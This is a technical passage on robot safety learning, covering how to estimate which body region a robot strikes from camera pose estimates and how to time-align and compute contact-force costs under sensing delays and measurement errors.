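The program then wraps each body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. The capsule's axis runs between two neighbouring joints, and its radius comes from a German standard for body measurements. Thumm, Frei and colleagues enlarge the capsules to allow for uncertainty and check whether the robot could enter them. To label a contact instead, a program can calculate the distance from the estimated contact point $c$ to each capsule. For a body region $b$ with joints at $a_b$ and $e_b$ and radius $\rho_b$, the distance is

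$$d_b = \min_{0 \le s \le 1} \big\| c - \big(a_b + s\,(e_b - a_b)\big) \big\| - \rho_b .$$

The simplest rule chooses the region with the smallest distance. A program can also give each region a probability, for example

$$P(b) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_b^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical error along one direction and $d_b$ counts as zero inside the capsule. Suppose the estimated contact point is 1 cm from the chest and 6 cm from the neck. If $\sigma$ is 2 cm, the chest has a probability of 99 percent. If $\sigma$ is 5 cm, its probability is only 67 percent.

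Capsules are too crude for some distinctions, such as telling the face from the back of the skull when one capsule surrounds the whole head. A fitted body surface can make these distinctions because it is a mesh whose points each stay at the same place on the body as it moves. A designer labels each point once on a standard body, and the program looks up the label of the point nearest the contact. *DreamHMR* (Xu, Gong and Liu, 2026) fits such a surface to ordinary video. It adapts a video-generating network by training it to draw the complete body, including hidden parts, with a fixed color for each place on the skin.

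### Errors in clear and occluded views

Xu and colleagues tested one version of their method on the same recordings with and without masks that hid parts of the image. The table gives the average errors.

| Quantity | Clear view (cm) | Partly masked view (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Body joints, relative to the pelvis | 5.4 | 10.6 |
| Body surface, relative to the pelvis | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| Hand joints, relative to the wrist | 3.1 | 5.8 |

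Masking doubles the error in the estimated body surface. This error is an average that includes visible parts, so the error at a hidden part is probably larger still. The network relies on neighbouring video frames to estimate the hidden parts. Replacing those frames with copies of the frame under test raised the error for body joints by 1.3 cm in masked views but only 0.3 cm in clear ones.

These results are close to the best available. In a separate test with masks, a larger version of the network had an error of 10.7 cm, compared with 11.5 cm for the strongest competing method. On three standard benchmarks without added masks, the larger network's errors were 4.9 to 5.8 cm.

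The evaluation aligns the estimated pelvis with the true one before measuring any of the body errors, so these errors don't include mistakes in where the person stands. If the program placed the whole person 20 cm too far to the left, the error in the table would not change, but the contact label probably would.

Tests in a robot's workspace cover more of the estimation process. *Evaluating Pointing Gestures for Target Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) used a depth camera to identify which of ten targets on a table a person was pointing at. The estimated positions were off by 3.0 to 3.3 cm for the dominant hand and 6.4 to 6.7 cm for the other hand. These errors are for positions on the table, not on the person's body. The paper lists occlusion among the problems that still limit people's choice of hand.

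Average errors also understate how large a region a program must consider to be nearly certain that it contains a given joint. Thumm, Frei and colleagues calculated spheres meant to contain each joint's predicted position with 99.99 percent probability, up to 0.4 s ahead. The median sphere had a volume of 0.09 m³, or a radius of 28 cm. A sphere of that size around a point on the upper chest also contains much of the face.

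### Why contact is a difficult moment

A robot that reaches a person's chest usually blocks part of the camera's view of it. The image near the expected position of one of the person's joints may then show the robot's forearm, and Xu and colleagues warn that such details can distort the estimated pose. Their network therefore estimates whether each detail belongs to the person and gives it less weight if it probably does not. In masked views, this weighting reduced the error for body joints from 11.3 to 10.6 cm.

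The person's own body can also block the camera's view. *Real-Time Arm Posture Estimation for Robot-Aided Physiotherapy via RGB-D–Robot Sensor Fusion* (2026) describes exercises in which a person holds on to a robot. In one of two trials, the program rejected the camera's pose estimate in a median of 19.3 percent of frames because the body hid parts of itself. For one participant, it rejected 74.2 percent.

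People also move when a robot comes close. A program that assumes a person is upright may mistake their face for their chest when they bend forward. If the chest is 40 cm above the hips and the face 70 cm, a forward lean of 55 degrees lowers the face to the chest's former height. Fast movement also blurs the image. *3D Human Mesh Estimation from Single View RGBD* (2025), which fits a body surface to the image from one depth camera, reconstructed one arm from a few visible points but misplaced a leg when the foot was moving and an arm when something hid most of it.

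Clothing and carried objects separate the visible surface from the body. A loose jacket may hang several centimetres in front of the chest, but a capsule's radius comes from a table of body measurements. If the robot hits a box held against someone's chest, the force reaches both the hands and the chest, but the program assigns all of it to the region nearest the contact point. If a second person is present, the program must first decide whose body the robot touched. Thumm, Frei and colleagues assume that only one person is present.

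In their 2024 safety framework, Thumm and colleagues describe an earlier method for limiting contact forces that assumes a known pose, a stationary person and a known contact point. A real collision can violate all three assumptions.

### When the errors exceed the distance between regions

The body-region label depends on where the contact is relative to the body, so errors in the pose, the camera calibration and the contact location all affect it. In an example case, the body-surface error is 6.1 cm in a clear view and 12.2 cm in an occluded one. The camera's calibrated direction is off by half a degree, which shifts a person 2 m away by 1.7 cm. The contact location error is 1.6 cm, the error of ContactFlowFilter, the particle filter with a neural network.

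If all three errors point the same way, they add up to 9.4 cm in the clear view and 15.5 cm in the occluded one. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the square root of the sum of their squares is 6.5 and 12.4 cm. UniTac predicts the contact point directly from joint readings, with a location error of 8.0 cm. With that error, the totals for independent errors become 10.2 and 14.7 cm.

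All of these errors are larger than the gap between the chest and a hand held 5 cm in front of it. The middle of the breastbone is perhaps 20 cm from the chin when a person looks straight ahead, and much closer when they look down. In an occluded view, the error can therefore be as large as the distance from the chest to the face.

An error changes the label only if it moves the estimated contact point across the border between two regions. If errors are Gaussian and equally likely in all directions, their standard deviation along any one direction is 0.63 times the average error. Under this assumption, the table gives the probability of crossing a straight border at various distances from the true contact.

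| Distance to the border (cm) | Clear view, 1.6 cm location error | Occluded view, 1.6 cm location error | Clear view, 8.0 cm location error | Occluded view, 8.0 cm location error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 40% | 38% | 41% |
| 5 | 11% | 26% | 22% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 10% | 6% | 14% |
| 20 | under 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.5% |

If the 400 N blow lands 10 cm inside the edge of the chest region, the program assigns it to the wrong region less than 1% of the time when the view is clear, but 10% of the time when the robot's arm hides the chest. Locating the contact more accurately helps mainly in clear views, because most of the error in blocked views comes from the pose estimate.

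The small percentages are probably too low, because large pose errors are more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts. When Thumm, Frei and colleagues used a Gaussian formula to size spheres meant to contain 99.99 percent of the joints, 0.68 percent fell outside, 68 times the intended share. The percentages also leave out errors in where the person stands. Calibration errors need separate attention because they don't average out. A camera that places everyone 2 cm too low will shift the estimated contacts toward the face in every episode.

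Because the robot and the person must be touching during contact, a program can partly correct its estimate of the body's position by shifting the estimated body until its surface meets the robot's. This removes errors perpendicular to the skin, which helps when the chest is the only surface nearby. Errors along the skin remain, and they can lead the program to label a contact on the upper chest as one on the neck. If a hand is in front of the chest, the program also has to choose which of the two surfaces to move to the contact point.

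### More cameras and other sensors

A second or third camera helps if the robot rarely blocks all the views at once. Many depth cameras cannot measure surfaces that are very close, so cameras mounted on the robot may lose track of the person just before contact.

A depth camera improves the estimated distance to visible body parts, but if the robot hides the person's elbow, the camera measures the distance to the robot instead. *Seeing Through Occlusion* (2026) corrects such errors by requiring the arm segments to keep a constant length. If the upper arm is 30 cm long and the elbow appears 24 cm to the side of the shoulder, Pythagoras' theorem gives a depth difference of $\sqrt{30^2 - 24^2} = 18$ cm. The program needs other evidence to decide whether the elbow is in front of the shoulder or behind it. The correction is also sensitive to small errors in the sideways distance when the arm is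 almost parallel to the image. A sideways distance of 29 cm gives a depth difference of 7.7 cm, while 28 cm gives 10.8 cm.

Body-worn markers make tracking easier and more accurate, but they must stay in view of the cameras. Inertial sensors on the limbs work without a line of sight. Both are easier to require of volunteers in a training laboratory than of people who share a home with the robot.

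Sometimes the robot can measure the person's posture. In the physiotherapy system, the person holds a known point on the robot, so the robot's joint angles give the position of the hand even when it is hidden from the camera. This works for a planned grip but not for an unexpected touch.

Capacitive sensing can detect a body through cloth. An electrode produces an electric field, and a nearby limb changes the electrode's capacitance by an amount that depends on its distance. In *Characterizing Multidimensional Capacitive Servoing for Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Erickson, Clever and colleagues (2021) mounted six electrodes, each 3 cm square, on a tool held by a robot. A trained model used their readings to estimate the limb's sideways position, vertical position and two angles. In a study with 12 participants, the robot moved along people's limbs and kept the tool within 1 cm of its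 target position on average. The robot touched only one participant, for less than 0.2 s.

That accuracy is far better than a camera's, and clothing doesn't block the sensor. But the method treats a limb as a uniform cylinder, so the electrodes can't measure position along the limb or distinguish the wrist from the upper arm. A camera would first have to identify the limb and roughly where along it the robot is. The electrodes could then show whether the robot is next to that limb or to something behind it.

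### Systems that combine pose and contact

A few systems already combine tracking of the person with contact sensing. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017), a dissertation about a wheeled robot called Trikey, describes the system closest to a labeller for contact costs. A rotating laser scanner maps nearby surfaces as 2 cm cubes, and the program treats cubes close to the robot's surface as contacts. It then divides the person's outline into one or two arms, an upper body and a lower body, and identifies the part at each contact. Torque sensors in the wheel drives provide the forces.

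The scanner also helps locate the contact. From wheel torques alone, Trikey's estimates of the contact's location were off by 4.5 cm on average and by up to 11 cm. In demonstrations with the scanner, the program distinguished touches by one hand, both hands and a thigh. However, it treats every nearby object as a person, and its only final labels are "left hand", "right hand" and "body", so a face and a chest would receive the same label. The dissertation reports no confusion rates.

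*A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction* (Lippi, Gillini and colleagues, 2021) uses an external camera system to track a person and locate the contact on a robot arm, then estimates the force from joint torques. Its neural networks classify a touch as deliberate or accidental. They do not label the touched body part, but the tracked pose could help to do so.

In a simulator, the exact body region is available without any sensing. *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (Huck, Ledermann and Kröger, 2021) uses this to search for dangerous situations. Its program divides the estimated collision force by the limit for the touched region. Before contact, it uses the robot part and body part closest to each other. A real robot could apply the same closest-pair rule when it has no estimate of the contact point, for example if its skin consists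 of large pads like those of Babayeva and colleagues, which identify the touched pad but not the position on it.

No published system appears to report how often it confuses a face with a chest during contact. The hand-recognition test by Albini and Cannata includes confusion rates, but it uses no information about pose and has no separate label for the face or the chest. The probabilities calculated above therefore cannot replace a test in which people touch a robot with known body parts while the robot blocks the camera.

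### What to do when the label is missing

A program still has to assign a cost when the camera cannot see the person. One option is to keep using the last known pose. On a standard set of recorded movements, this gives an average error of 2.4 cm after 80 ms and 8.8 cm after 400 ms, according to results that Thumm, Frei and colleagues cite. An outdated pose can make the cost too high or too low, depending on how the person has moved.

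Their own system predicts the person's movement instead. If a new pose looks unreliable or the person disappears, the system uses the position it predicted earlier. It accepts new predictions again after three reliable poses in a row. The stored predictions cover ten frames at 25 frames per second, so they run out after 0.4 s. On recordings with no robot in the way, the system accepted a new prediction at only 75 percent of time steps, partly because it is set to reject about 10 percent of normal inputs. The researchers caution that their probability guarantee does not cover reused predictions.

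Another option is to assign no penalty to a contact without a label. This biases the total penalty downward, most often where the robot hides the person from the camera. A press under the robot's forearm could go unpenalized even if the force sensor measured it perfectly.

A designer can also assume a fixed region. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024) uses the limits for the back of the hand, because the hand is often the part most likely to collide with a robot and has stricter limits than most other parts. The paper suggests that a vision system could later supply the actual region. A contact cost based on the hand's limits would use the correct force limit for the chest, which is the same, but would penalize a blow to the face too little.

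When the body-region label is missing, the cautious choice is to apply the strictest limit, typically the face's. Most industrial installations have to use this limit, according to Zanella and colleagues. If the force estimate is correct, this rule never makes the cost too low, but it often makes it too high. The table compares the hinge costs of a 400 N transient contact without a label.

| Rule for a missing label | Cost if the robot hit the chest (N) | Cost if the robot hit the face (N) |
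|---|---|---|
| Correct region, for comparison | 120 | 335 |
| No charge | 0 | 0 |
| Back of the hand | 120 | 120 |
| Face | 335 | 335 |

Applying the strictest limit greatly reduces performance. Zanella and colleagues calculated that the average safe speed for a Franka arm is 1.546 m/s for transient contact with the chest and 0.217 m/s for contact with the face. A policy that must never exceed the face limit would therefore have to move at about a seventh of the speed acceptable for the chest.

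A compromise is to use the strictest limit among the regions that the robot could plausibly have touched. The program starts from the last reliable pose, enlarges each body part as time passes to allow for movement, and ignores regions that could not have reached the contact point. If the robot touches someone's knee 0.1 s after the camera last recorded them standing upright, the program can rule out the face, but it can't do so if the person was already bending down.

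## Delay, sampling and assigning a cost to the right action

The estimates of contact force and body region arrive at different times, and the robot has usually moved on to other actions by the time both are ready. The training program therefore has to match the force to the pose at the moment of contact, then assign the resulting cost to the action that led to the contact.

### The timeline of one blow

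A robot can measure or estimate force more often than its learned policy chooses an action. The Franka FR3 arm in *Tune to Learn* (2026) runs its low-level control loop 1,000 times per second, and a momentum observer could run at the same rate, while the policy chooses an action 50 times per second. The UR5e arm in *Wrench-ACT* (2026) updates its control 500 times per second and its policy makes about 50 decisions per second, but its program reads the force and camera images only 60 times per second. The policy in *Multi-Resolution Tactile Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Manipulation* (2026) is slower, at 15 commands per second.

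Estimating a person's pose takes longer. *OmniRobotHome* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a furnished home with 48 synchronized cameras. An image reaches the computer's memory 45 ms after exposure. Finding the body's keypoints in each view takes 20 ms, waiting for the slowest of the required views takes 44 ms, and combining the views takes 21 ms. The 3D pose is ready 131 ms after exposure, and a new one follows about every 40 ms.

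The table shows the blow to the chest for a robot with this camera system, a momentum observer with a gain of 50 per second, and a policy that acts every 20 ms.

| Time after first touch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0–20 ms | The policy reads the force for the first time during the contact |
| 19 ms | The true force peaks at 400 N |
| 30 ms | The force estimate peaks |
| 38 ms | The contact ends |
| 131–171 ms | The first pose from an image taken after the touch is ready, and the program can calculate the cost |
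| 500 ms | The transient limit would stop applying if the contact had continued |

The cost arrives six to nine policy steps after the step in which the contact began. For comparison, the system by Thumm and colleagues takes 66 ms of computing time to estimate a pose and predict the person's movement. In *Social Humanoid* (2026), a humanoid that responds to people takes a median of 308 ms from camera image to robot command, including the time to generate its motion.

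### Peaks between policy steps

Suppose the force sensor is perfect, but the program records only one reading at each policy step. Let $T$ be the duration of a half-sine pulse and $\Delta$ the time between readings. If $\Delta$ is no longer than $T$, the worst case has two readings equally far from the peak, and the higher of them is

$$F_{\text{read}} = F_{\text{peak}} \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi \Delta}{2T}\right).$$

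For the 38 ms blow and a reading every 20 ms, the highest reading can be as low as 68 percent of the peak, or about 270 N, which is below the 280 N limit. Only about 4 percent of these blows are timed so that every reading falls below the limit. But the hinge cost drops whenever the highest reading misses the peak, and it averages 76 N over all possible timings instead of 120 N.

If the interval $\Delta$ between readings is longer than the pulse duration $T$, the program misses the pulse with probability $1 - T/\Delta$. At one reading every 20 ms, it misses a 10 ms pulse half the time. At 15 readings per second, it misses the 38 ms blow 43 percent of the time. Many real impacts fall between these two durations. *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* estimates 20 to 30 ms for a padded robot hitting a bucket. With a reading every 20 ms, the largest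 reading in the worst case is half the peak for a 30 ms pulse and almost zero for a 20 ms pulse.

A momentum observer stretches the pulse, so the program is less likely to miss it. But the observer also lowers the peak, and sampling then lowers it further. For the chest, sampling can reduce the observer's estimate from 245 N to 185 N.

The control loop can easily avoid this loss because it has the readings that the policy skips. It can store the highest force since the last policy step and pass that value on. At 1,000 readings per second, one reading is always within half a millisecond of the peak. Averaging the same 20 readings underestimates the peak, because the average includes the low forces on either side of it. The table compares the three methods when each blow is penalized once, at its highest recorded value.

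| Value recorded every 20 ms | Recorded peak of the 38 ms blow (N) | Average hinge cost of the 38 ms blow (N) | Recorded peak of a 10 ms pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 270–400 | 76 | 0–100% |
| Average of 20 readings | 241–356 | 40 | 16–32% |
| Maximum of 20 readings | 400 | 120 | 99–100% |

Averaging preserves the impulse, so it suits a linear cost summed over time. A weakness of taking the maximum is that it also keeps upward noise spikes.

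Isaac Lab, a framework for training simulated robots, includes a hinge cost based on the largest force in a short history (*Source code for isaaclab.envs.mdp.rewards*). The history should cover exactly one policy step, because a shorter one can miss a peak and a longer one can count the same peak in more than one step.

Even then, the program can penalize one blow twice. The force on the chest stays above 280 N for about 19 ms, so this period nearly always spans two policy steps. If the boundary between them falls exactly at the peak, both steps have a maximum of 400 N and the hinge costs add up to 240 N. The total averages 196 N over all timings of the boundary. To penalize the blow once, the program has to keep a single maximum for the whole contact and calculate the cost when the contact ends.

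Applying a penalty at every step can also penalize a hard blow less than a light touch. *HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a humanoid trained with a fixed penalty, applied at every 20 ms step, for each monitored body part whose stored maximum force exceeds 1 N. A light touch that lasts a second therefore incurs about 17 times the penalty of a 38 ms blow, however hard the blow is. This is reasonable for discouraging unwanted contact in general, which is the penalty's purpose, but not for protecting people from impacts.

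### Matching the force to the pose

A program that combines the newest force reading with the newest pose is combining data from two different moments. In Lee and colleagues' system, the newest pose is always between 131 and 171 ms old. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 21 cm in 131 ms, which is more than the typical pose error even in an occluded view.

Suppose someone is holding a hand in front of their face and pulls it away just before the robot arrives. The robot hits the face with 530 N, but the old pose still shows the hand in between. The program therefore applies the hand's limit of 280 N instead of the face's limit of 65 N, and calculates a hinge cost of 250 N instead of 465 N. The opposite error occurs if the person raises a hand to protect their face just before contact. The robot hits the hand with 260 N, which is within the hand's limit, but the program applies the face's limit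 and calculates a cost of 195 N instead of zero.

Time stamps solve most of this problem. The program stores recent poses with the time of each exposure, waits until it has one pose from before the contact and one from after, and interpolates between them. With poses 40 ms apart, a hand that accelerates steadily at 20 m/s² stays within 4 mm of its interpolated position. But if the hand is moving at 1.6 m/s and stops abruptly halfway between two images, the error is 1.6 cm.

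An image's time stamp has to record when the camera exposed it, not when it arrived. In Lee and colleagues' system, images arrive 45 ms after exposure, which would put a fast-moving hand 7 cm out of place. They trigger all the cameras with one signal and look up the robot's state at the cameras' time stamps, which keeps the timing error below 16.7 ms, or 2.7 cm of hand movement. A program that assigns contact costs should also subtract the known lag of its force estimate before it looks up the pose.

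### How long the contact lasts

The program also needs the duration of the contact to choose between the transient and quasi-static force limits. The quasi-static limit for the chest is 140 N. If a robot pins someone's chest against a wall with a steady 200 N, it exceeds that limit by 60 N, but a program that treats the contact as transient assigns no cost because 200 N is below the transient limit.

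Some systems make this assumption deliberately. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) treats every potential contact in a pick-and-place task as transient. This is appropriate only if the person can always move away, but a robot that learns in a home will work near walls, tables and beds, which can block the person's way.

A program can also misjudge the duration by splitting one contact into several. In the experiments for *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, a KUKA iiwa arm stayed against the measuring device after the impact and oscillated. The researchers measured the initial impact as ending at the first minimum of the force. If a training program restarted its half-second timer at each such minimum, it would classify the whole press as a series of transient contacts. The pressing force exceeded 140 N in some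 of these tests, even with padding. A gap in a tactile skin's readings could restart the timer in the same way. A safer rule is to count a new contact only after the force has stayed near zero for a set time, such as a tenth of a second.

COVR's safety test protocol *Test Robot Arm for Collision with Fixed Object* (2021) notes that the force in clamping can have a transient phase followed by a quasi-static one. Suppose a collision peaks at 400 N and then continues as a press of 200 N, exceeding the transient limit by 120 N and the quasi-static limit by 60 N. If the program counts only the larger excess, the cost is the same as for a blow without the press, so the policy has no incentive to let go. Adding the two excesses gives 180 N and keeps that incentive. But the quasi-static excess is known only half a second, or 25 policy steps, after the first touch.

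### What a late cost does to learning

The simplest program adds each cost to whatever step it is storing when the cost becomes available. For the blow to the chest, it would assign 120 N to a step in which the arm may already be retreating. The total for the episode is still correct, so the program can check it against the budget. But if the arm was retreating, the program has penalized the one action it should encourage.

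Many algorithms use a cost critic, a learned function that predicts the cumulative future cost from a state and an action. Training moves the prediction for each step toward that step's cost plus the prediction for the next step. In principle, this links a delayed cost to the blow that caused it, but only if the states in between contain information about how hard the blow was.

Suppose one touch in ten is the 400 N blow, the other nine are gentle, and the robot's retreat looks the same after every touch. The critic averages one cost of 120 N and nine of zero, so it predicts 12 N for every retreat. For the step before the retreat, it also predicts 12 N, whether the touch was hard or gentle. Training then does not steer the policy toward the gentle touch.

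In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards*, Han, Ren and colleagues (2021) analyze a related problem, in which the learner receives the reward for several steps as one lump at the end. They give an example where an ordinary critic assigns credit wrongly even though the policy is already optimal and all the data come from it. They also cite earlier results in which performance fell severely with lumps of only five steps, which is 100 ms for a policy that acts 50 times per second. They address the problem with a critic whose input includes all states and actions since the last lump. With lumps of 15 to 20 steps, a basic version outperformed a standard algorithm on many of the simulated control tasks.

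Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, report more reassuring results. They trained two algorithms on four simulated tasks and delayed every reward by a fixed number of steps. Performance dropped clearly only when the delay reached about 100 steps, although it declined quickly on the hardest task, a walking humanoid. Delays in observations and actions, which they tested up to 20 steps, did more harm.

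The type of reward may explain part of the difference. When a robot walks steadily, its reward changes little from one step to the next, so a fixed delay hardly matters. A lump reward, like a contact cost, is zero at most steps and then large. The results of Han and colleagues are therefore probably the better guide to contact costs, but neither group tested them.

A late cost can also be lost if the episode ends before it arrives. A contact at a random time in a 10 s episode has only about a 1 percent chance of falling in the last 131 ms, but some training programs end the episode because of the contact, as one Isaac Lab rule does when the force exceeds a threshold. In simulation the force is available immediately, so the program can still assign the cost. On a real robot with a 131 ms delay, the same rule would end the episode before the cost arrived, and the only penalty for the hardest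 blows would be the reward lost by stopping early.

The robot's own software can cause a similar loss. In the soft-skin experiments, the KUKA iiwa stopped logging data whenever a collision triggered its safety response.

### Writing the cost back to the earlier step

The program can prevent both problems by withholding steps from the learner until their costs are known. It time-stamps each step and keeps it in a buffer for perhaps 0.7 s, long enough for the pose to arrive and for the half-second limit to pass. It then adds the cost to the step in which the contact began and releases the completed steps. When the episode ends, the program keeps processing sensor data until the buffer is empty. The learner runs 0.7 s behind the robot, which hardly matters when training takes hours. Variable delays, such as the wait for the slowest camera, cause no problems because the time stamps determine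 where each cost belongs.

The program doesn't need to move the cost back any further, even though the robot may have started the swing many steps before the contact and an arm moving at 1.33 m/s cannot stop within one 20 ms step. The earlier states include the arm's speed and its distance from the person, so the cost critic can learn to predict the blow from them.

Without a time stamp, a program can try to infer which steps caused a late reward. *InferNet for Delayed Reinforcement Tasks* (2021) trains a network to divide a delayed total reward among the individual steps. On CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, an agent with delayed rewards could not fully solve the task, but an agent with the inferred rewards did as well as one with immediate rewards. This is an easy test because the true reward is the same at every step. A contact cost belongs to only one or two steps out of hundreds,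 and time stamps identify them directly.

Adding recent actions to the state addresses a different delay, the one in the policy's own observations. As *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (2020) explains, an observation more than one step old does not reflect all the actions that the robot has already sent to its motors. The same observation can then lead to different outcomes. Alves Neto (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays*, describes the usual remedy, which is to include the recent history in the state. For an observation that is $d$ steps old, a compact version is

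$$x_t = (s_{t-d},\, a_{t-d},\, \dots,\, a_{t-1}),$$

where $s$ is an observed state and $a$ an action. For a seven-joint arm and a delay of seven steps, this adds 49 numbers to the policy's input. Alves Neto warns that larger inputs can slow learning.

This method alone does not assign a late cost to the right action. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) uses such a state and assumes that each reward arrives together with its state. A contact cost violates that assumption when the joint readings are current but the cost cannot be computed until a camera pose arrives. A designer who cannot assign costs back to earlier steps could also add the peak force of the last contact to the state. In the earlier example, the critic could then distinguish a retreat after a hard blow from one after a gentle touch.

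Much longer delays also affect the penalty multiplier $\lambda$. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the multiplier can lag behind changes in the policy when cost estimates are late. A delay of 0.7 s is too short to matter for $\lambda$. But if a designer labels the contacts overnight from recorded video while training continues, the policy could go through thousands of updates with a multiplier based on its old behavior.

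## How measurement errors change the expected cost

Even if the program assigns every cost to the right step, the estimates of force and body region still contain errors. A single wrong value matters little because the learner averages over many contacts. Training depends on the expected measured cost, which is the average measured cost over many repetitions of the same contact. The same sensor error can raise this average for one cost formula and lower it for another.

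### Noise that averages to zero

Let the true peak force be $F$ and the measured force be $\hat F = F + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear cost is then correct on average, because $E[\hat F] = F$.

*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a linear safety reward when training a robot arm to pick small objects from a person's open palm. During contact, this part of the reward is 50 N minus the contact force, whether the force is below or above the paper's 50 N limit. A reading that is 10 N too high therefore lowers the reward by as much as a reading that is 10 N too low raises it.

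With a hinge cost, the two errors no longer cancel. If the true force is exactly at the limit, a reading 10 N too high adds a cost of 10 N, but a reading 10 N too low can't push the cost below zero. Jensen's inequality is the general rule: for a function $f$ whose graph never bends downward, $E[f(X)] \ge f(E[X])$. For Gaussian noise and a true force $d = F - L$ above the limit, the expected hinge cost is

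$$E[\hat c_{\text{hinge}}] = d\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(z)$ is the area under it to the left of $z$. At the limit, $d = 0$ and the expected cost is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. Noise of 10 N therefore produces an average cost of 4 N where the true cost is zero.

The expected indicator cost is the probability that the reading exceeds the limit, $\Phi(d/\sigma)$. The table shows both costs for noise of 10 N.

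| True force relative to the limit (N) | True hinge cost (N) | Expected measured hinge cost (N) | Probability of a measured violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0 | 0.1 | 2% |
| −5 | 0 | 2.0 | 31% |
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| +5 | 5 | 7.0 | 69% |
| +20 | 20 | 20.1 | 98% |
| +120 | 120 | 120 | 100% |

The program misses a force 5 N over the limit 31 percent of the time, and falsely penalizes a force 5 N under the limit equally often. The 400 N blow to the chest is 12 standard deviations above the chest limit, so noise of this size affects neither of the blow's costs.

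The total count can be wrong even when the error rates are equal. If nine contacts reach 275 N and one reaches 285 N, only one exceeds the 280 N limit, but the program counts 3.5 violations on average. If nine reach 285 N and one reaches 275 N, it counts 6.5 on average instead of 9.

A tolerance above the safety threshold reduces false penalties but increases misses. *GentleHumanoid* applies its indicator penalty only when the force exceeds the threshold by more than 10 N, to keep the policy from becoming too cautious. With 10 N of noise, this tolerance would lower the chance of penalizing a force at the threshold from 50 to 16 percent, but raise the chance of missing a force 5 N above it from 31 to 69 percent.

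With the squared penalty of Madan and colleagues, noise raises the expected cost even when the true force is far above the limit. For the blow to the chest, the cost without noise is 14,400 N², and noise with a standard deviation of 10 N adds its variance of 100 N², an increase of less than 1 percent. For a force exactly at the limit, the same noise raises the expected cost from zero to 50 N².

Recording the highest of several readings turns zero-mean noise into an upward bias, even for a linear cost. Suppose a robot presses steadily on a chest with 130 N, which is 10 N below the quasi-static limit, and each reading has independent noise of 10 N. The highest of the 20 readings in a policy step averages 149 N and exceeds the limit in 97 percent of steps. Over a full second, the highest of 1,000 readings averages 162 N. Real readings are often filtered, which makes neighbouring errors similar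 and reduces this bias.

### Errors that do not cancel

Many sensing errors do not average to zero. In the simulated assembly tasks in *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics* (Bagci, Bi and colleagues, 2026), the measured force is a low-pass-filtered wrist signal that the program samples 15 times per second. Filtering and sampling can each lower a brief peak but cannot raise it.

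The simplest error of this kind is a gain $g$ below one, so that $\hat F = gF$. A linear cost falls by the same percentage as the force, but a hinge cost falls by more because the program subtracts the full limit from a reduced force. As long as the reading stays above the limit, the fraction of the hinge cost that disappears is

$$\frac{(1-g)F}{F-L}.$$

For the blow to the chest, a reading 10 percent too low reduces the hinge cost by a third, from 120 N to 80 N. For a 300 N blow, the same error reduces the hinge cost to zero. The indicator cost changes only for forces between $L$ and $L/g$, here 280 to 311 N, where the program misses the violation.

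Noise cannot make up for a low gain, because it raises the expected hinge cost by at most $0.4\sigma$. With a gain of 0.9 and 10 N of noise, a 300 N blow has an expected hinge cost of 0.8 N instead of 20 N. A gain above one makes all three costs too high or leaves them unchanged.

A detection threshold creates a dead zone, a range of forces that the program records as zero. If the program leaves readings above the threshold unchanged, a threshold below the contact limit affects only the linear cost. If the program instead subtracts the threshold from every reading, the hinge cost falls too. With a 20 N threshold, the program records the 400 N blow as 380 N, which reduces its hinge cost to 100 N. If the threshold is above the limit, the program misses every violation between the limit and the threshold.

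Designers sometimes adjust the threshold. *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* compared four sensitivity settings in collisions at a speed where the predicted force exceeds 280 N in some arm postures. A contact cost computed from such a skin's readings would change with the setting, even if the robot moved the same way.

Saturation limits the largest force a sensor can record. Suppose an episode contains nine light touches of 15 N and one 400 N blow to the chest. The table compares an exact sensor, one that records forces below 18 N as zero, and one that saturates at 250 N.

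| Sensor | Linear total (N) | Hinge total (N) | Violations counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 535 | 120 | 1 |
| Ignores forces below 18 N | 400 | 120 | 1 |
| Saturates at 250 N | 385 | 0 | 0 |

The two faulty sensors lose similar amounts of linear cost, 135 N and 150 N. One loses light touches that were all acceptable, and the other loses the high-force reading that contained the only violation. A designer who compares them by average error over all contacts could therefore rate them about equally, even though one never registers a violation of the chest limit.

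When a sensor saturates at a force above the limit, the share of the cost it misses depends on how severe the violations are. Suppose the excess force follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 N, so that small violations are more common than large ones. A sensor that saturates 60 N above the limit then misses 37 percent of the total hinge cost, although it detects every violation.

Missed contacts lower the expected value of any cost that is never negative. If the program registers a contact with probability $q$ and measures it correctly when it does, the expected cost is $q$ times the true cost. At 15 readings per second, $q$ is 57 percent for the blow to the chest, so the expected hinge cost is at most 68 N. Dividing by $q$ would correct the average only if $q$ were known and the same for all contacts. The program registers the 17 ms blow to the face only 25 percent of the time,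 so a single factor based on chest contacts would still penalize face contacts too little.

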